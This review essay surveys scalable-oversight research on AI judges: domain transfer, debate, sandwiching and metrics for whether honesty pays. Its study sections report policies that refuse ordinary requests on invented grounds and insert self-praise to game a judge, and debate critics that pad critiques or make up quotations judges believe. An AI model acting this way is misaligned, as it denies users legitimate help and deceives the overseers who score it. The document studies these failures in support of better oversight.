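To test whether updating a judge in one domain helps it in another, the judge must learn from new labels in the first domain while judging a policy optimised against it in the second. Kimi K2's critic was trained this way, but its developers reported no comparison with a critic that lacked the updates. Meta researchers trained a judge on their policy's current mathematics answers but measured the benefit only in mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen.

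### The March 2026 study of reasoning judges

In their experiment on general requests, such as essays and advice, Liu and colleagues treated marks from the larger model gpt-oss-120b as ground truth. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those marks and used each judge to train policies. Then gpt-oss-120b, the "gold-standard" judge, marked the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests. All the requests came from one collection, so a change of domain could not explain a failure.

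The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 marked answers. One group learned to give a mark directly, much as a scalar judge does. The other group learned to reason first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its marks. Reinforcement learning then mainly taught these reasoning judges to finish their analyses in a usable form.

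Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the top mark of 9 from the judge used to train them. But gpt-oss-120b's marks for policies trained with the direct-marking judges rose for a while and then fell a long way. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either. gpt-oss-120b's marks for policies trained with the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

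The researchers read roughly 100 answers from one of the apparent successes, a small Llama policy. It consistently refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text to influence the judge, including praise for its own response, and gpt-oss-120b gave such answers high marks. The reasoning judge had probably learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its strengths.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers, the same Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. It also beat the far larger Kimi K2, though the two scores may come from different judges. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the Llama policy scored only 39.1. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs, used similar tricks to reach 90.8 on creative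 writing and 86.2 on hard prompts. The Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark, so not every policy found an exploit that worked this widely.

#### Agreement, rubrics and copied reasoning

The smaller judges' accuracy was almost no help in predicting these results. The table shows how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on answers collected in advance, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows how gpt-oss-120b's marks for the policies had changed by the end of training.

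| Judge | How it was trained | Agreement | Marks for its policies |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 14B, direct marks | Marks only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, direct marks | Marks and rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | Copied reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning | Copied reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Rose |

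For the rubric comparison, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each request. The 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when scoring the policies. Before the judge had any training, the rubrics raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9. After training, the judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, but the policies trained against it still learned to exploit it.

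The comparison between the two 4-billion-parameter judges matters more for transfer. Their agreement differed by less than a point, but only the policies trained with the judge that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. Correctness labels supply no reasoning to copy, and J1 and Heimdall learned from rewards for right verdicts. That makes them more like the judge that failed here, though each started from a different model and used different data.

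Longer reasoning also helped. Judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's shortest analyses, which averaged 43 tokens (words or parts of words), agreed with that model less and were exploited more severely by policies than judges trained on analyses of nearly 1,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs and had already added rules against them to the judge's instructions, but the policy learned a version that still worked. Even after they added rules against that version, gpt-oss-120b failed to recognise it. In this small test, the first correction did not carry over to a new variant even within the same domain.

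Written rules may correct a judge less effectively than training on labelled examples, which Liu and colleagues recommend for future work. Mathematics offers an easy way to test this, because a refusal to solve an equation never matches the reference answer, so an automatic check would label it wrong. Researchers could train a judge on those labels, then see whether it stops rewarding refusals to write essays.

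### Whether debate asks less of transfer

Debate might reduce how much skill has to transfer. An opponent who knows where an answer goes wrong can point to the error, and the judge then has to assess only that step. Suppose a hospital plan promises to save £12 million a year, and a critic points out that it counts £2 million of that twice, once under laboratories and once under purchasing. A judge trained on mathematics could check this by comparing two lines of the budget, without knowing how to run a hospital. If critics exposed nine in ten of the bad answers that the judge would otherwise accept, its error rate would fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and the policy's chance of getting at least one bad answer accepted in 50 attempts would fall from 92 to 22 per cent.

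The argument depends on the two sides disagreeing about something the judge can check. They may instead disagree about a forecast, such as how many patients will use the remaining emergency department, or about a value judgement, such as how much travel time should count. The judge must also decide how much the disputed step matters, since a plan with a £2 million mistake may still be the better one. Kenton and colleagues point out that even in mathematics, a flawed step does not show that the final answer is wrong. Their judge had to rule on the final answer, so it might still have had to solve the problem itself.

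The critic also chooses what to dispute, and training optimises that choice against the judge too. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic often made up quotations, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply brought the policy's accuracy nearly back to the level it reached with the normal judge. The researchers could see all this because the problems had known answers. On a hospital plan, developers would find it hard to tell whether a word limit was stopping tricks or cutting off good explanations.

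A critic, too, must persuade the judge as well as be right. Kenton and colleagues could train a critic to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they used ground truth as the reward, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth.

#### Early experiments on reading and reasoning

In the first experiments with language models, Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a story that only the debaters could read, which gave debate an advantage it would lack in most oversight. According to the review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped, but the benefit shrank when the judge could see the story too. Part of the benefit seems to have come from debaters finding the relevant passages. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, where a weaker judge could see the whole problem,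 and found that debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser. Neither study trained its judges for the task.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, using people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies about stories. In a consultancy, a lone adviser argues for one answer. Before this training, GPT-4-Turbo sided with the adviser 72 per cent of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. The study then used the fine-tuned judge to train a small Llama model to win debates about stories that the judge could not read. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a lone adviser to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

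This is good evidence that optimising debaters can help a judge instead of fooling it, but not evidence of transfer between domains, because the judge learned from the same kind of question it later judged. It also learned to predict people's verdicts, which were sometimes wrong, instead of the correct answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, comes closer to testing the narrow step. Untrained judges saw a programming problem or visual puzzle, a stronger model's answer, and a critic's comments. Debate improved verdicts for three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only the model that wrote the answer. For those three pairs, the rate at which judges accepted bad answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected good answers stayed about the same. Accepting bad answers is the kind of error that matters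 most under optimisation, but the experiment did not train any policies.

The critics helped by giving the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which a program fails. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so the help did not come from gradually narrowing the dispute. For the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judges also checked the work much less often after a critic had responded, and tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Narrowing a dispute to one step makes judging easier only if the judge checks that step. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics, says that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

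#### Contested claims and persuasive style

Debate also helps people judge some publicly contested claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0. The single adviser lowered accuracy most when it argued for the wrong side to people who had started out right, and only 49.3 per cent of those judgments stayed right.

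In the same study, AI judges reached 69.8 per cent accuracy with debate, and 78.5 per cent when prompted with the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people. None of the human or AI judges had been trained to judge debates. The claims were controversial, but the correct answers came from scientific papers that both debaters could cite. A dispute about cloth masks is therefore closer to a question that takes a lot of work to check than to a disagreement about values.

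Newer results are less encouraging for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. They started below chance partly because about half of them already held a false belief about the topic. The researchers gave some AI judges true or false beliefs through their prompts. Without such prompts, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Other AI judges changed little or had mixed results. Again, nobody had trained the judges for the task.

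Carro and colleagues also tested whether debate's corrections carry over to other claims. People who read a debate about one claim and then judged a related one were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about the same as people who judged the claim they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign of transfer, but the 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the groups could plausibly be more than 10 points in either direction. Any transfer could also come from learning a fact about a technology, which is different from learning to resist a persuasive trick.

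People judging a debate can still be swayed by persuasive tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people tried to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two accusers. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive device, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so a random sample might show a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would select for such devices in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever wins.

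Some evidence suggests that better judges can keep up with stronger debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths debate and judge questions with known answers. On three of four question sets, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at winning debates, whichever side they argued. Even so, the researchers estimate that oversight by debate would succeed only 51.7 per cent of the time when the overseen model is 400 rating points stronger than the judge, a large gap. Their estimates for the three other kinds of oversight they tested were 9 to 14 per cent.

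These experiments leave the narrow-step argument largely untested, because their judges were either untrained or, in Arnesen and colleagues' work, trained on the kind of question they went on to judge. If debate requires less transfer, training a judge on mathematics should improve its verdicts on contested claims more when a critic points out the disputed step than when the judge reads only the answer. Comparing trained and untrained judges, each with and without a critic, would measure that difference.

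## Testing a judge where ground truth is missing

Transfer is easiest to measure on questions with known answers, but developers need it least there because they could train the judge on those answers. For questions like the hospital plans, experimenters need substitutes whose answers somebody knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can evaluate, or research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff.

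### Sandwiching

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching in 2021, for a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. The experts check the results only after the non-experts are satisfied. A method that repeatedly passes this check on the first attempt might also work on questions that no expert can check.

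Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, in which people talked to a model without training it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions, and another answered reading questions under a five-minute limit.

| | Exam questions (%) | Timed reading (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
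| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but they were overconfident. At 99 per cent confidence, the group vote was right on 81 per cent of the exam questions and 88 per cent of the reading questions. The experiment was small, with five people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group for doing too well without help, and they told participants the right answer after every question, which nobody could do in real oversight.

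Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. Part of the gain may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question its overseers can.

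Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments, with two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first experiment, 192 people answered correctly 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after talking to a model. The model's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better to accept all of them. In the second, 106 people read a model's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They were right 74 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent if the model also suggested what to look up. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

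A test of a trained judge needs to compare it with a judge that approves every answer. If a policy gives the right diagnosis in 75 per cent of cases, a judge that approves every diagnosis is right 75 per cent of the time. A judge trained on mathematics has to beat that figure before its accuracy is evidence of skill.

In such a test, the developers would take the role of the non-experts. They would train the judge on mathematics and choose all its settings without medical labels, and then specialists would mark its verdicts once. Suppose the developers instead tried 20 versions of the judge on the same 100 medical cases and reported the best score. If every version had a true accuracy of 65 per cent and their errors were independent, the best would typically score about 74 per cent, which would overstate transfer by nine points. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of cases would correct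 this error.

Sandwiching can use open-ended tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise guide a model as it writes a requirements document for a program, and an expert evaluates the document. But sandwiching still needs experts whose verdict everyone accepts, so it cannot settle disputes over values.

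A judge could also pass every sandwiching test by predicting what the experts would say, like the human simulator in the thought experiment about the diamond.

A judge can be tested on problems that were solved after its training data ends, using the actual outcomes as labels. This gives some protection against mistaking a judge that predicts expert opinion for one that judges well. If most experts expected a hospital merger to shorten waiting times and it lengthened them, a judge that predicted their opinion would be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing older models, since more problems have been solved since their training. The labels are noisy, though. An epidemic can make a good hospital plan turn out badly, and nobody learns how the rejected plan would have worked.

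### Holding out whole domains

Developers with labels in many domains can train a judge on all but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each domain. The table shows five of ten verifiable domains in an invented example.

| Domain left out | Untrained (%) | Trained on the other nine (%) | Trained on this domain (%) | Share of gain transferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 60 | 76 | 80 | 0.80 |
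| Programming | 55 | 70 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Chemistry | 62 | 77 | 82 | 0.75 |
| History | 64 | 80 | 84 | 0.80 |
| Tax law | 58 | 73 | 78 | 0.75 |

Suppose the other five domains give similar shares. An eleventh domain drawn at random from the same pool would have only a 1 in 11 chance of having the lowest share. But hospital plans do not come from that pool. The developers picked the ten domains because they have checkable answers, and that may be why the judge does well on them.

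A judge that prefers the more definite answer could produce the same ten results as a judge that checks the reasoning. A developer who thought these two habits equally likely before the test should still think so after it, even if the test covered ninety more domains of the same kind.

A more useful test would hold out a domain where the two habits lead to different verdicts. For example, each question could be missing a necessary fact, so that the right answer is that nobody can tell. The labels would be as reliable as in mathematics, but a judge that prefers definite answers would get the questions wrong. GENIES used similar targets to expose rules that had not shown up on ordinary subjects.

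The order of the results matters as well as their average. The mathematics judge in VersaPRM helped most in subjects that use mathematics. If the share falls as domains become less like mathematics, the average over ten domains probably overstates what to expect for hospital plans.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a test on held-out data of Jury-on-Demand, a system that predicts which AI judges will be reliable on a given item and combines their scores. In one task, the system judged whether answers based on retrieved documents were relevant. The researchers held out each of three data sources in turn, and the system beat single judges and fixed juries on all three. In another test, it did well on three held-out sources but worse on SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries. The three relevance sources resemble one another, so the system had to generalize only slightly to succeed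 on them.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Accuracy can be a poor measure of oversight even when all the answers are known. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge that believes whatever it hears, true or false. Such a judge would look very accurate when listening to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems.

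They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. An agent, the model under oversight, argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. After each run, the judge gives a probability to the answer it heard the agent defend. Then

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.6, the difference in log probability is log(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because they come from different runs. The judge that believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so its difference is zero and an agent gains nothing by telling the truth.

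The measure suits a judge whose scores will train a policy, because it shows which behaviour the training would reward. Suppose training the judge on mathematics left its probability for true diagnoses at 0.8 but cut its probability for false ones from 0.6 to 0.4. The difference in natural log probability would rise from 0.29 to 0.69, giving the policy a clearly stronger incentive to be honest about medicine.

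Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as agents. The judge alone scored 1.24 on a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2, and debate raised this to between 1.37 and 1.42. When the judge could question a single adviser, the score was only 0.28 to 0.37, so a dishonest adviser did almost as well as an honest one. This small demonstration used an untrained judge and did not test transfer.

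Experimenters need to know the right answer to tell each agent what to argue and to identify which argument was honest. For example, they can't instruct an agent to defend the wrong hospital plan without knowing which plan is wrong. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do well on their benchmark may work only in domains with ground truth.

They also recommend looking at the worst cases. If the difference is 0.5 on nine topics and −0.5 on a tenth, the average is still 0.4, but training would reward lying about the tenth. In principle, the measure could be extended to open-ended work by replacing true and false answers with quality ratings, but someone would have to supply those ratings.

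### Experts as the standard

Suppose one hospital plan in each pair is better, and each expert identifies it 80 per cent of the time. If the experts' mistakes are independent, two of them agree on 68 per cent of pairs. A perfect judge would agree with any one expert on 80 per cent of pairs. A judge that had learned to copy that expert's mistakes would agree on every pair and so rank higher by agreement, despite being right on only 80 per cent of them.

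Taking the majority verdict of three experts would raise the perfect judge's score to about 90 per cent, but only if the experts' mistakes are independent. If all three learned the same wrong rule of thumb in training, adding experts makes the panel more consistent without making it more accurate.

Researchers often accept a judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. They usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges agreed with the combined labels of five experts at kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. This is good evidence that the judges could replace those experts on that benchmark, but it doesn't show that the experts were right.

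People sometimes agree only weakly when they judge the same items. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models give up a position when users challenge it. On 30 items they both rated, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395, and the AI judge agreed with them at 0.405 to 0.469. The researchers attribute the low agreement more to ambiguous cases than to a failing of the judge, and they may be right. But the people and the judge could also make the same mistakes, which would raise their agreement, and these figures can't show whether that happened.

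Sometimes more than one verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that raters usually have to choose a single option even if they would accept two. Two people who agree that a comment is borderline can then give it opposite ratings by chance.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five AI judges on comments that people had rated for toxicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet best matched the most common rating, so it would be selected by that measure. The researchers then assumed that 30 per cent of the people who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label. Under that assumption, Claude agreed with people on whether to block a comment 55 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the best of the five judges. If the share was 20 per cent or less, Claude was the best choice. It is impossible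 to work out the true share from the ratings, because nobody asked the raters which other options they would have accepted.

Asking raters to mark every option they find reasonable would help test a judge on the hospital plans. If most of the board would accept either plan, a judge makes no mistake by choosing one of them. It makes a serious error when it approves a plan that hardly anyone would accept.

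A plan may also be too broad for any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can only rule answers out. For example, a cardiologist might know that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, and the one an expert rules out is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. If an AI system chooses the ruled-out diagnosis in 10 per cent of cases, its error rate is about three times that, or 30 per cent, so its accuracy is about 70 per cent. This estimate is noisier than one from full labels because any sampling error also triples. The estimate also depends on experts being right about what they rule out.

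### The dispute over fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike of Anthropic argues in the January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* that alignment looks increasingly solvable. But Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although much of its scalable oversight research went into them. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning can't help with them. If so, tests on those tasks may be a poor guide to fuzzy tasks that do require reasoning.

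Leike does not think this has to block the automation of alignment research. The aim is a model about as good as human alignment researchers, who could still read and understand its work. Much of alignment research has measurable results, such as the performance gap recovered in oversight experiments. Where results are harder to measure, researchers could write a rubric, train against it and revise it until it became hard to exploit. They could also collect examples of good research taste, or let models try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting ones. Taste takes up only a small part of alignment researchers' time, so automating everything else would still help a lot.

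Several of these measures need an outside standard. Calculating the performance gap recovered requires known answers, so it measures progress on verifiable questions that stand in for unverifiable ones. Revising a rubric works only if someone notices that a model has exploited it.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that people systematically misjudge. Training on human approval for these tasks would favour the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. They consider training on a related task that is easier to check, which they call a training proxy. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope of becoming good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn their faults, and nobody could tell without a way to judge the new tests.

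They also worry that studies combined as evidence may share the same error. Suppose ten studies indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance is 10 per cent. Repeating a study with the same model averages out random errors but doesn't correct a false assumption that the model makes every time.

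A reply published under *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would make the same ones. It adds that all research involves fuzzy judgments, even about what to plot and which results to mention, so nobody can check them all separately. It also predicts that these judgments will get worse as models take on work that people haven't shown them how to do.

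Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern, but expected people to keep checking the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and prompt the models to avoid them. Leike also thought that most small judgments matter little and that human-level research needs little generalisation beyond what researchers can demonstrate, but called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points. The critic answered that models that read and produce research very quickly could develop a taste that people cannot follow. Developers would then have to choose between trusting it and slowing the work down.

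Leike's answer on correlated errors works for errors that people can see. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with errors that people can't see, which more checking by the same people would not reveal. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them, but they were not experts, and alignment researchers may be better at checking work in their own field. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers some support for the pessimistic view. It attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, though this cause is suspected rather than measured.

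*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so experience there cannot settle the matter yet. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would address the disagreement more directly. One team would have a model hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. If several teams searched, giving half of them a judge trained on mathematics would also show whether its skill transfers to research, at least for errors that someone knew how to plant.
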